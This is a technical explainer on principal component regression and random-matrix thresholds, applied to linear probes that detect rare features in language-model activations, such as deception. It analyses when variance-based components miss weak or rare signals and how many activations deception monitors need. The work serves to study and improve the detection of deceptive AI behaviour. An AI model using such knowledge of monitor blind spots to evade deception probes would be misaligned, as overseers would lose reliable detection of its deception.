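# Principal component regression, weak factors and the detection of rare features in language-model activations

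## Probes built on principal components, and two ways they can fail

Principal component regression (PCR) predicts an outcome from a large number of measurements. It reduces the measurements to a few scores along the directions in which the data vary most, called the leading principal components, and then fits an ordinary regression on those scores. Brownlees, Guðmundsson and Wang (2024), in *Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization For Principal Component Regression*, trace the method back at least to work that Hotelling and Kendall published in 1957, and economists have long used close relatives of it to forecast one economic series from many others. Researchers now use the same method on the internal state of language models, for example to detect whether a model is lying. Some of what they most want to detect happens rarely and has only a small effect on that internal state. Statisticians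 know that the leading components can miss weak signals, but whether the limits they have found also apply to language models is an open question.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. The vector's width, p, is in the thousands, for example 3,584 for Google's Gemma-2-9B and 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, two small models with public weights.

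A probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, trained to predict some property of the text or of the model's behaviour from the model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples and stores one activation x for each, such as that of the last token or the average over a response. The researcher then finds weights w and an intercept b such that the score $w^\top x + b$ is high when the property is present and low when it is absent, usually by logistic regression. A cruder method sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical result from Bürger and colleagues, in which, after some preprocessing, a linear classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

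Accuracy is a poor measure for rare properties, because a probe that always answers "no" is right 99% of the time about a property present in 1% of examples. Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

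### Why cut thousands of dimensions to tens

The main reason to build probes on principal components is a shortage of labels. When activations have more dimensions than there are labelled examples, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the probe will work on new text. Projecting the activations onto a few dozen components removes most of that freedom. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on 113 classification tasks with at most 1,024 labelled examples each, and as few as two in their data-scarce experiments. One of the five standard methods they compared was principal component analysis (PCA) regression. They used validation data to choose the number of components, from 1 to 100, and fitted logistic regression with no further penalty, so truncation was the only guard against overfitting.

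Another reason to use principal components is stability. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared probes they had trained by different methods to detect rhetorical questions on Twitter and Reddit. They projected the activations onto 64 components to reduce noise and make the comparison more stable. They justified this by the widely held view that activations lie close to a low-dimensional surface, so that a few components hold most of the variation relevant to a task. That may well be true of rhetorical questions, which made up about half of their Twitter data, but it is much less obvious for a property that hardly ever occurs.

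Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, kept the top 100 principal components partly because the earlier components align better with features that other interpretability tools find, which makes them easier to describe in words. They say they are not claiming that the earlier components generalise better.

### The recipe, step by step

1. Centre the data. Subtract the mean activation $\bar{x}$ from each of the n activations, and stack the results as the rows of an n × p matrix X.
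2. Compute the sample covariance matrix $S = X^\top X / n$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of S and sort them by eigenvalue. Each eigenvector is a direction in activation space, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it. Keep the top k as the columns of a matrix $\hat{V}_k$. These are the leading sample principal components.
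4. Compute k scores for each example, $z_i = \hat{V}_k^\top (x_i - \bar{x})$, and regress the labels on the scores to get k coefficients c.
5. Map the coefficients back to full width, $w = \hat{V}_k c$. The result is an ordinary probe direction, which a researcher can compare with directions from other datasets, as Yao and colleagues did.

Activation-PCA probes usually replace the least squares in step 4 with logistic regression. For their deception probe, Yoo and Skapars averaged the layer-15 activations of Llama-3.1-8B over each response, rescaled every coordinate to mean zero and variance one, kept 100 components, and fitted a logistic regression to labels of "honest" and "deceptive". Rescaling changes the covariance matrix and therefore the components, so two teams that keep the top 100 components of the same activations can get different subspaces if only one team rescales them.

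The labels are used only at step 4, so a researcher can compute components from far more text than anyone has labelled. The drawback is that components are discarded without regard to the labels. Brownlees and colleagues point out that PCR is equivalent to least squares with the weight vector constrained to be orthogonal to every discarded sample component. Changes in an activation along the discarded directions therefore cannot change the probe's score, however closely they track the label.

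### Spikes, factors and rare features

The sample covariance S estimates the population covariance Σ, the matrix we would get from unlimited data. The eigenvectors of Σ are the population components. How much the sample components differ from them depends heavily on the aspect ratio γ = p/n, where n is the number of observations used to compute the sample components. Classical statistics assumes γ is close to zero, but with 1,024 activations from Gemma-2-9B it is 3.5.

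Much of the theory uses a deliberately simple Σ, the spiked covariance model, which consists of uniform noise plus a few directions of extra variance:

$$\Sigma = \sigma^2 \Big( I + \sum_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j v_j v_j^\top \Big)$$

Here σ² is the noise variance, each $v_j$ is a unit vector (a spike), and the spike strength $\theta_j$ is the extra variance along $v_j$ divided by σ². *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* describes the single-spike version, in which each observation is a random multiple of one fixed direction plus noise in every coordinate.

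Economists start from hidden variables, called factors. Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, use the standard pair of equations

$$x = \Lambda f + e, \qquad y = g^\top f + \varepsilon$$

in which a few factors f drive both the measurements x and the outcome y, and the matrix of loadings Λ records how strongly each measurement responds to each factor. Factor strength is the exponent a for which $\Lambda^\top \Lambda / p^a$ settles down to a fixed positive definite matrix as p grows. With a single factor, this means that the sum of its squared loadings grows like $p^a$. A factor that moves every measurement by a similar amount has a = 1 and counts as strong. One that moves only about √p of them (64 out of 4,096) has a = 1/2. If the sum stops growing altogether, a = 0, which is the case of the spiked model with fixed θ. The exponent describes growth,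 so a single language model with a single width does not have one. To assign it one, a researcher needs a family of models of different widths, or an assumption.

Language-model features are often either present or absent, so a natural way to measure how common one is is by its prevalence, π, the share of examples in which it is present. In the Twitter data of Yao and colleagues, 2,332 of 4,997 questions were rhetorical, so π was 0.47. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive training examples between 5% and 95%. When a deception monitor is in ordinary use, the prevalence of deception might be far below 5%.

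Prevalence and spike strength are connected by simple arithmetic. Suppose that a feature, when present, shifts the activation by a fixed vector δ, independently of the noise. The feature then adds variance π(1 − π)‖δ‖² along its direction, and with uniform noise it is a spike of strength

$$\theta = \pi (1-\pi) \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

At π = 0.5 the factor π(1 − π) is 0.25, and at π = 0.01 it is 0.0099. The rare feature's spike is therefore about 25 times weaker, even though each occurrence shifts the activation just as far.

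### Omission error and estimation error

In a simple case where activations have only two coordinates, a feature is present in 1% of examples and shifts the activation upwards by 2 units. The rest of the variation is Gaussian noise, with variance 1 vertically and variance 9 horizontally, where differences of topic, for example, spread the data out. A probe on both coordinates puts all its weight on the vertical one and reaches an AUROC of 0.92. If the researcher keeps only one component, it is the horizontal one, because the total variance is 9 horizontally and 1.04 vertically. The score on that component is unrelated to the feature, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. This is omission error, the loss of signal that lies outside the k population components the researcher keeps. Collecting more activations would not fix it, because the horizontal direction has the largest population variance.

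Change the picture so that the noise has variance 1 in both directions and the feature shifts the activation sideways. The variances are now 1.04 horizontally and 1 vertically. The top population component is exactly the feature's direction, and keeping one component omits nothing. But the researcher has only a sample. With 1,000 activations, the gap between 1.04 and 1 is smaller than the chance variation in the two sample variances, and the top sample component can point almost anywhere. If it lands 60 degrees off, the AUROC is 0.76; at 90 degrees it is 0.5. This is estimation error, signal lost because the sample components differ from the population components. Here more data does help: with 100,000 activations the typical tilt is about 5 degrees and costs next to nothing. (Had the feature been present in half of the examples, 1,000 activations would have brought the tilt down to about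 3 degrees.)

Both errors have exact counterparts in the theory of PCR. Let β be the best linear weights for predicting the outcome from the full measurements, and let $\lambda_j$ and $v_j$ be the population eigenvalues and eigenvectors. The omission error is

$$\sum_{j>k} \lambda_j (v_j^\top \beta)^2$$

that is, the variance of each discarded component times the squared weight that the best predictor would have given it. The sample size n appears nowhere in this expression. Brownlees and colleagues also prove a lower bound for Gaussian data in which the whole signal lies in the discarded components and those components have variance 1. With high probability, PCR's squared error then exceeds that of the best linear predictor by at least a sixth of ‖β‖², and collecting more data does not shrink that gap.

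*A note on the prediction error of principal component regression* (Hucker and Wahl, 2022) analyses estimation error by comparing PCR with an "oracle" that uses the population components. The oracle still has the omission error, plus an error of order k/n from fitting k coefficients to noisy outcomes. Real PCR matches the oracle's worst-case guarantee, up to a constant, if n is large compared with both k and the ratio of the total discarded variance to the largest discarded eigenvalue. When the discarded directions are uniform noise, that ratio is p − k, the number of discarded directions, so n must exceed p by some constant factor. Labelled probing datasets are usually much smaller than that.

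Without such a condition, the top population component may explain the outcome completely while the top sample component explains none of it. Green and Romanov (2024) note this in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, where they study the case in which p and n grow in proportion. The amount of data therefore has to grow relative to the width of the activations. If n and p both double, γ stays the same and the sample components need not get any closer to the population components.

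Collecting more activations, which need no labels, reduces estimation error but not omission error. To reduce omission error, the researcher has to keep more components or choose them by some rule other than variance. In the first picture above, keeping both components restores the AUROC of 0.92. With thousands of dimensions, however, raising k brings back the overfitting that truncation was meant to prevent.

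### The question, and four answers to it

A researcher wants to detect a feature that is present in a small share π of examples and whose shift δ overlaps little with the directions in which activations vary most. The researcher computes principal components from n activations of width p, keeps the top k, and fits a probe on the scores. When does that probe rank positive examples above negative ones nearly as well as the best linear probe on the full activation?

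Work on the spiked model, including Green and Romanov's, suggests that weak signals are lost. With uniform noise, the sample components carry no information about a spike whose strength is below √γ. Econometricians, however, hold that weak factors can be recovered with enough data. Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, prove that component estimates converge to the truth for any factor strength strictly between 0 and 1, given suitable conditions on the noise. An older school, which Green and Romanov associate with Hotelling and Jolliffe, objects to choosing components by variance, since a low-variance component can matter for the outcome. People who build probes tend to find that truncation has little effect on performance in practice. When Yao and colleagues kept only 64 components, the AUROC of their difference-of-means probes changed by less than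 one percentage point.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different errors. The spiked-model and weak-factor results concern estimation error, while the dispute over variance concerns omission error. A measured change in AUROC combines both errors, and both may be small for a common feature.

The theorems and the probe experiments also come from separate literatures. Statisticians and econometricians mostly bound squared error for numerical outcomes as n and p grow to infinity, whereas interpretability researchers measure AUROC on yes-or-no labels in models of fixed width. No published work appears to apply the consistency theorems directly to activation probes. Applying a threshold or convergence rate from the theorems to probes is therefore an inference, and its reliability depends on how closely real activations match the assumed covariance.

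## The view that weak signals vanish below a threshold

The theory of large random matrices gives the gloomiest answer about weak signals, and also the most exact one. Take the spiked covariance model with one spike of strength θ and noise of variance 1, and let n and p grow together so that p/n settles at γ. If θ is no greater than √γ, the leading sample component ends up at right angles to the spike. If θ is greater than √γ, the squared overlap between the two (the squared cosine of the angle between them) tends to

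$$\frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta}$$

When there are as many observations as dimensions (γ = 1), PCA does not detect a spike of strength 1, while spikes of strength 2 and 5 give squared overlaps of 0.5 and 0.8. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) treats these formulas as the classical benchmark for PCA in high dimensions and notes that PCA can fail in this way even when the data are Gaussian.

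### Why there is a threshold

PCA chooses directions by their sample variance, and among thousands of directions, some will have a large sample variance by chance. When the data are pure noise with variance 1 in every direction, the nonzero sample eigenvalues spread between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)², where γ is the width of the activations divided by their number. For 1,024 activations of width 3,584, the largest is about 8.2, although no direction has a true variance above 1.

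A spike gets a sample component of its own only if its eigenvalue clears the top of this range. To see when that happens, rotate the coordinates so that the spike lies along the first one, and let λ be its sample eigenvalue. Eliminating the other coordinates from the eigenvector equation leaves, for large n and p,

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\theta} = 1 + \gamma \int \frac{x}{\lambda - x}\, dF(x)$$

where F is the distribution of the noise eigenvalues. The integral measures how much extra sample variance a direction can gain by tilting away from the spike, towards noise coordinates that happen to correlate with it in the sample. As λ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls. At the top of the noise range, λ = (1 + √γ)², the right side equals 1 + √γ. The two sides can therefore meet above the noise range only if (1 + √γ)²/(1 + θ) is smaller than 1 + √γ, which is the condition θ > √γ.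 They then meet at λ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ), which is larger than the spike's true variance of 1 + θ. Below the threshold the spike has no eigenvalue of its own, and its direction is smeared over a great many sample components, each with a vanishing share.

Johnstone introduced the spiked model. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found the transition in complex Gaussian data, and Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, studied the Gaussian case in which all but a few population eigenvalues equal one. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, trace the transition to earlier work in physics, by Edwards and Jones on disordered magnets and by Watkin and Nadal on unsupervised learning. They also show that for some noise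 spectra the overlap jumps from zero to a sizeable value at the threshold, and that in those cases informative components appear well below the threshold in finite samples. With uniform noise, the overlap grows smoothly from zero.

### From prevalence to spike strength

Let u be the unit vector along which a present-or-absent feature shifts the activation, and let δ now stand for the length of that shift in noise standard deviations. The feature's spike strength is then θ = π(1 − π)δ². Putting this into the condition θ > √(p/n) and solving for n gives

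$$n > \frac{p}{\pi^2 (1-\pi)^2\, \delta^4}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, with p = 4,096, and a shift of three noise standard deviations, the numbers come out as follows.

| Prevalence π | Spike strength θ | Activations at the threshold | Positive examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 810 | 405 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 6,200 | 620 |
| 0.01 | 0.089 | 516,000 | 5,200 |
| 0.001 | 0.0090 | 51 million | 51,000 |

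A shift of three standard deviations is large. If the direction u were known, a probe along it would have an AUROC of 0.98 at any of these prevalences, because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of positives. PCA uses no labels and finds directions only by their variance. Halving the prevalence of a rare feature halves the variance it creates, which quadruples the number of activations PCA needs and so doubles the number of positive examples. The number of activations needed also falls with the fourth power of δ, so a feature with π = 0.01 and a shift of six standard deviations reaches the threshold at about 32,000 activations.

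At the threshold, the overlap is still zero. With 2 million activations, the 1% feature has a squared overlap of about 0.73 with the leading sample component, and a probe using only that component would have an AUROC of 0.96.

Random matrix theorists usually state the theorem for Gaussian data, but a mixture of examples with and without a feature is not Gaussian. *CLT for spiked eigenvalues of a sample covariance matrix* confirms that differences between the means of a mixture create spiked eigenvalues, but it covers the eigenvalues' fluctuations and not the directions. For directions, *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) uses the transition to derive a condition under which spectral methods, including PCA, can detect Gaussian clusters. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) gives the same condition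 as necessary and sufficient. For two equally common clusters, this condition reduces to θ > √γ.

The threshold and the overlap formula also apply to clusters of unequal size, at any fixed prevalence, if the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. This is an inference from Green and Romanov's assumptions. They assume only that the data are a linear transformation of independent coordinates, which need not be Gaussian but must have slightly more than four finite moments. Rotating the activations so that u is the first axis gives independent coordinates, of which the first is a two-part mixture and the others are pure noise.

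PCA also makes no use of the lopsided distribution that a rare feature produces. If a feature is present in 1% of examples, most activations lie in one place and a few lie far off to one side. *Rank-one matrix estimation* (2018) examines this in a related problem, the detection of two communities of unequal size in a network. When the problem is scaled so that the split always creates the same variance, the spectral threshold is the same for all community sizes. But once the smaller community has less than about 21% of the members, the communities can in principle be found in much heavier noise than that threshold allows. Approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that does use the shape of the distribution, still has the same threshold as the spectral method in this problem. So the threshold limits PCA, and perhaps other practical methods without labels, but data below it can still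 contain enough information to detect the signal.

### Components computed from a labelled set

Suppose now that a researcher computes the components from 1,024 labelled examples, using a model of width 3,584. Then γ is 3.5 and the threshold is 1.87. A feature that shifts the activation by three noise standard deviations exceeds the threshold only if it is present in between 29% and 71% of the examples. A feature present in 1% of them would have to shift the activation by almost 14 noise standard deviations.

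A feature can clear the threshold and still be recovered poorly. When the feature is present in exactly half of the examples, θ is 2.25 and the squared overlap is 0.12, which puts the leading sample component at 70 degrees to the feature. A probe on that component would have an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.98 along the true direction. The component would also be hard to recognise as a signal, because its sample eigenvalue should be about 8.31 and the largest noise eigenvalue about 8.24.

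### What many weak components hold together

However, a probe rarely uses a single component, and a regression can combine many components that are each almost useless. Green and Romanov derived the exact limit of PCR's squared error as n, p and k grow in proportion, for a wide range of covariances, and checked the formulas against simulations with a few hundred observations. Their results cover the case that matters here, a single spike in uniform noise, with an outcome that depends on the measurements only through the spike.

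Since the whole signal lies in one population component, one might expect k = 1 to be best. Often it is not. It follows from their formulas that PCR should keep the leading sample component together with every other component whose sample eigenvalue exceeds

$$\chi = \frac{(1+\theta)(\gamma+\theta)}{R+\theta}$$

where R is the variance in the outcome that the spike explains, divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. If χ lies above the noise range, it is best to keep only the leading component. If χ lies below the noise range, it is best to keep everything, and if it lies inside, a fraction. In the example with θ = 2.25 and γ = 3.5, the leading component alone is best only when R is below 0.02, that is, when the outcome is almost pure noise. Keeping everything is best when R is above 22. The rule minimises the error in the estimated weights and the error on the training examples. For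 new examples the best fraction is generally different, and Green and Romanov found it numerically.

For a yes-or-no label that records the feature itself, R equals θ. The cut-off is then 4.2, and the rule keeps about 350 of the 1,024 sample components, although only one of them stands out from the noise. If the feature is present in 10% of the examples, it falls below the threshold and no single component aligns with it, but the rule still keeps about 260. These counts are rough because Green and Romanov assume that the amount of noise in the outcome doesn't depend on the measurements, which isn't true of yes-or-no labels.

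This happens because the noise components together capture more of the spike than random directions would, even though each is nearly at right angles to it. When p exceeds n, all the sample components together contain a share (1 + θ)/(γ + θ) of the spike's squared length. A random subspace of the same dimension would contain 1/γ, or 29% in the example. For the feature present in half of the examples, the share is 57%, of which the leading component contributes only 12 percentage points. At a prevalence of 10%, the share is 42%. It changes smoothly as θ crosses the threshold. Green and Romanov therefore warn against the common practice of keeping only the components whose eigenvalues visibly stand out before running a regression.

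This helps little with rare features. At a prevalence of 1%, all 1,024 components contain 30% of the feature's squared length, compared with 29% for a random subspace of the same dimension. The top 100, the most that Kantamneni and colleagues allowed, contain 3.2%, compared with 2.8% for 100 random directions. Even with perfect weights on the 100 scores, the probe could not exceed an AUROC of about 0.65, and with 100 random directions the ceiling would be 0.64. For the feature present in half of the examples, the ceiling with the top 100 is about 0.87. Green and Romanov's result therefore seriously weakens the threshold view for common features of moderate strength but leaves it almost intact for rare ones.

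PCR is also not always the right tool for collecting scattered signal. Green and Romanov compare it with ridge regression, which keeps every direction and penalises large weights. Ridge with the best penalty always does better when the measurements are uniform noise with no spike, but PCR does better when a sufficiently strong spike carries the signal.

### Shrinkage that no choice of k repairs

Even a component that points in the right direction can get the wrong weight. *PCA in High Dimensions* lists upward bias in the sample eigenvalues, along with errors in the direction of the eigenvectors, among the main surprises when the number of variables p is comparable to the sample size n. *De-floored Principal Component Regression* (Zhao, 2026) shows how this bias affects predictions.

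The mechanism is easiest to see in the n × n matrix of inner products between examples, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the sample covariance once both are divided by n. Thousands of weak directions each add a little to the inner product of every example with itself, and the total is nearly the same for all of them. Between two different examples the contributions mostly cancel. The weak directions thus add an almost constant amount, the noise floor a₀, to every eigenvalue, where a₀ is their total variance divided by n. A component whose own variance in the sample is s shows up with an eigenvalue of s + a₀. PCR divides by this inflated number when it computes the coefficient, so the coefficient shrinks by a factor of

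$$\frac{s}{s+a_0}$$

If s equals a₀, PCR halves the coefficient. Changing k does not fix this, because k determines which components enter the regression but does not change the eigenvalues PCR divides by. Zhao proves that when the data are Gaussian and the floor is nearly constant and comparable to the variance of the signal components, PCR's error stays above a fixed fraction of the signal at every k. A corrected method subtracts an estimate of the floor, such as the average of the discarded sample eigenvalues, before dividing. Its error then becomes negligible relative to that of PCR with the best possible k. In one set of simulations, with six signal components that together contributed a variance of 1 to the outcome, the corrected method's advantage in squared error grew from 0.06 with 45 observations to 0.18 with 180.

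The floor is not always harmful. Zhao notes that other researchers have treated it as automatic regularisation, since it stabilises the coefficients of weak components. The theorem also assumes that the number of effective weak directions grows much faster than n, which makes the floor nearly flat. At γ = 3.5 the floor is far from flat. The noise eigenvalues average 3.5 but range from 0.8 to 8.2, so subtracting the average is no longer the best correction. For a single visible spike in this regime, Zhao shows that the best correction multiplies the coefficient by 1 + γ/θ, which is about 2.6 for the feature present in half of the examples.

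Zhao's results concern squared error, but a probe's AUROC depends only on how it orders the examples. If the probe uses one component, or several with equal s, the shrinkage multiplies every score by the same positive number and the AUROC does not change. The ordering changes only when at least two retained components help to predict the label and their variances differ, because the shrinkage then tilts the probe towards the component with more variance.

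A small calculation suggests that this tilt is usually mild. Suppose two independent components carry equal evidence about the label. Each has an AUROC of 0.86 by itself, and the best combination has 0.93. If one has s = 10a₀ and the other s = a₀, PCR keeps 91% of the first coefficient and 50% of the second, and the AUROC falls by less than 0.01. It would drop below 0.88 only if the second component's variance were less than about a tenth of a₀. A feature that is both rare and spread over components of very different variance could lose that much AUROC, but for most probes the floor affects the size of the scores more than their order. Size is still important for a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score, because shrunken scores cluster around the average and fewer positives reach the alarm level. Resetting the alarm level on held-out examples fixes this.

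### Computing the components from unlabelled text

So far γ has been large because the researcher computed the components from the labelled examples. But only step 4 of the recipe needs labels, and anyone who can run the model on ordinary text can collect millions of activations using only computing time. According to *A Guide for Sparse PCA*, Johnstone and Lu proved that the leading sample component converges to the true one if and only if p/n tends to zero. Because the model's width is fixed, a large enough corpus can bring p/n arbitrarily close to zero.

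In the idealised model, this works well for a feature that occurs in 1% of the corpus. Two million activations give the leading component a squared overlap of 0.73, so the labelled examples are needed only to determine its sign and scale. Zhao's floor is a total variance divided by n, so it nearly disappears too, falling from 3.5 in the labelled set to about 0.002. If the researcher instead computes the components from the 1,024 labelled examples, neither benefit applies, however large the language model's training corpus was.

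The relevant prevalence is that in the data used to compute the components, and it can be much lower in a corpus than in a labelled set. Researchers often build labelled sets in which about half of the examples are positive, as with the rhetorical questions of Yao and colleagues. In ordinary text the same feature may occur once in a thousand activations or once in ten thousand. By the formula above, nπ²(1 − π)²δ⁴ must exceed p. For the same δ, 1,024 balanced examples give this quantity the same value as 64 million activations in which the feature appears once in a thousand. If it appears once in ten thousand, a shift of three standard deviations needs about 5 billion activations to reach the threshold. These figures assume that all activations are independent observations, but those from neighbouring tokens are not.

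A researcher who suspects where a feature occurs can detect it with fewer activations by computing the components from text that is likely to contain it. For deception, that text might be conversations in which the model has a reason to deceive. Raising the prevalence tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, cuts the number of activations needed by a factor of about 100, without labels on individual examples. The researcher still needs some idea of what to look for, which is often missing for the behaviours that worry people most.

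More text also does not reduce omission error. With 2 million activations, the sample eigenvalue of the 1% feature is 1.114 and the largest noise eigenvalue is about 1.093. The feature ranks first only because the noise has the same variance in every direction. If just 100 other directions have a population variance of 2, say from differences in topic or style, a probe on the top 100 components will miss the feature however many activations are collected.

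The calculation also takes θ as given, but in a wider model the same feature might shift more coordinates, so that ‖δ‖² grows with p. The threshold in n would then rise more slowly than p, or even fall. Green and Romanov study such a case, where every additional measurement carries some information about the same few hidden variables. As measurements are added, the leading sample components approach the true ones, and the best k equals the number of hidden variables. Econometricians assume this kind of growth, so they are more optimistic about weak signals.

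## The view that weak factors are recoverable with enough data

Economists who forecast inflation or employment often have more than a hundred monthly series (N, which corresponds to p for activations) and only a few hundred months of data (T, which corresponds to n), so N is not much smaller than T. They still trust principal components because they expect the total signal, but not the noise in any single direction, to grow as they add series.

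### When the signal grows with the width

For strong factors (a = 1), Stock and Watson showed in 2002 that PCR forecasts converge to the forecast one would make if the factors were visible. Later work put the error at the order of 1/√p or 1/√n, whichever is larger, with no condition on the ratio p/n. At the other extreme, a = 0, Onatski showed in 2012 that the component estimates are inconsistent. Bai and Ng (2023), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, filled in much of the range between. They proved that the estimated factors converge on average for any a above 0, provided that

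$$\frac{p^{1-a}}{n} \to 0$$

This view nearly follows from the threshold results, although it appears to contradict them. If θ grows like p^a in the overlap formula, (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ), then γ/θ behaves like p^(1−a)/n, and the overlap tends to 1 when that ratio tends to zero. If a = 0 and n and p grow together, γ/θ converges to a positive number and the overlap stays below 1. The substitution is heuristic, since the formula is for fixed θ, but it leads to Bai and Ng's condition. The two literatures differ in their assumptions about how θ changes as p grows, and very little in their accounts of PCA.

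If p = 4,096 and a = 0.25, then p^(1−a) is 512, an eighth of the width, and n must be large compared with 512. For a rough sense of how large, we can set the unknown constant in the growth law to 1, so that θ = p^0.25 = 8. The overlap formula then gives the following.

| Activations n | p^(1−a)/n | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 5,120 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 51,200 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

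A few thousand activations are enough, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands or millions that rare features needed under the fixed-spike calculation. But a spike strength of 8 is not weak by the standards of probing. To reach that strength, a feature present in half of the examples would have to shift the activation by 5.7 noise standard deviations, and a feature present in 1% of them by 28.

By the overlap formula, the sample component overlaps with the spike only if n exceeds p/θ², and it aligns closely with the spike only if n is also large compared with p/θ. If θ grows with p, it eventually rises well above 1, which makes p/θ the larger number, so econometricians need only the second condition. Rare features can have θ below 1, which makes p/θ² larger. The feature with a prevalence of 1% and a shift of three standard deviations has θ = 0.089, so p/θ is 46,000 but p/θ² is 516,000. A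 researcher who relied on the econometric condition and collected ten times p/θ, or 460,000 activations, would still be below the threshold.

### What converges, and how the noise matters

"Consistency" covers several claims in this literature. The estimate of a loading may converge (how strongly one measurement responds to the factor), or the estimate of the factor's value in one observation, or the forecast. For the factor values, Bai and Ng show that the average squared error is of the order

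$$\frac{1}{p^{a}} + \Big(\frac{p^{1-a}}{n}\Big)^2$$

The term 1/p^a does not depend on n, so more observations do not reduce it. It comes from the noise in each observation, which would blur the factor even if its direction were known exactly. Only more measurements per observation can average this noise away. With p = 4,096 and a = 0.25, the term is 1/8, giving a typical error of about a third of the factor's standard deviation. The best linear probe on the full activation is subject to the same noise, so this error counts less against PCR.

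The required factor strength depends on whether the noise is independent across observations. Choi and Yuan worked out this dependence for noise that may also be correlated across measurements. The table gives the factor strengths for which convergence is proved when n and p grow at the same rate.

| What converges | Noise independent between observations | Noise dependent between observations |
|---|---|---|
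| Each loading | a > 0 | a > 0 |
| Factor value in each observation | a > 0 (Choi and Yuan) | a > 1/4 (Choi and Yuan); a > 1/3 (Bai and Ng) |
| Forecast | a > 0 (Boot and Keijsers) | a > 1/3 (Boot and Keijsers) |

The result in the row on loadings is weaker than it looks. Choi and Yuan point out that when a is below 1, at most about p^a of the p loadings can stay away from zero. An estimate of zero would also be "consistent" for all the others. A probe needs the whole direction, for which the relevant condition is p^(1−a)/n → 0.

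The fractions in the right-hand column are probably due in part to how the results were proved. Bai and Ng needed a > 1/2 to attach confidence intervals to the estimates. Choi and Yuan traced that requirement to the method of proof and lowered it by comparing the estimates with versions computed after removing the noise of one measurement. If the noise is independent in both directions, their intervals for the factor values work for any a above 0. So the proofs for dependent noise don't cover a feature with a = 0.25, but nobody has shown that PCA fails there.

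Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so a researcher who computes components from every token of a text is probably in the right-hand column. Averaging over each response, as Yoo and Skapars did, brings the samples closer to independence but makes n much smaller.

Bai and Ng find that when factors differ in strength, the weakest one determines the result for the whole set. The strong factors in a set of activations, such as language or topic, may be recovered almost perfectly, but this is not evidence that a weak one will be.

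### Forecasts, and ridge regression as soft thresholding

A probe is closer to a forecast than to an estimate of a factor, which makes Boot and Keijsers the most relevant of these papers. They keep as many components as there are factors and regress the outcome on them. If the noise is independent between observations, the forecast misses its target by an error of order

$$\frac{1}{p^{a/2}} + \frac{1}{n^{1/2}}$$

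so long as p^(1−a)/n → 0. One detail of their construction carries over directly to probes. They compute the components without the observation they want to forecast, so that its noise is independent of the errors in the loadings. A researcher should likewise keep test examples out of the data used for the components.

With dependent noise, and n and p growing together, the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{p^{a/2}} + \frac{1}{p^{(3a-1)/2}}$$

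which vanishes only for a > 1/3. Collecting observations faster than p grows does not rescue a weaker factor, because their general bound includes a term p^((1−3a)/2) with no n in it. At p = 4,096 and a = 0.25 this term is 2.8, before an unknown constant, for a factor whose standard deviation is about 1. A bound that large promises nothing. If n grows more slowly than p, say like p^b with b below 1, their sufficient condition is a > 1 − 2b/3 for dependent noise and a + b > 1 for independent noise.

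Boot and Keijsers also compare PCR with ridge regression. Both methods can be described by what they do to the contribution of each sample component to the forecast. PCR multiplies it by 1 for the top k components and by 0 for the rest, which is hard thresholding. Ridge multiplies the contribution of component j by

$$\frac{\hat\lambda_j}{\hat\lambda_j + \mu}$$

where λ̂_j is the sample eigenvalue and μ the penalty. Components with large eigenvalues pass almost intact, those with small ones fade, and there is no cut-off. This is soft thresholding. A weak factor has an eigenvalue not far above the noise, so a penalty light enough to let the factor through also lets in a good deal of noise.

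In theory, PCR has an advantage over ridge when loadings are weak, because ridge forecasts are consistent under the same conditions but can converge more slowly. For example, when the noise is dependent and n and p grow together, the second term in the bound is 1/p^((3a−1)/4) for ridge and 1/p^((3a−1)/2) for PCR. With independent noise, the two methods converge at the same rate unless p outgrows n. Random projections, which regress the outcome on random combinations of the predictors and average over many draws, behave like ridge in all these cases.

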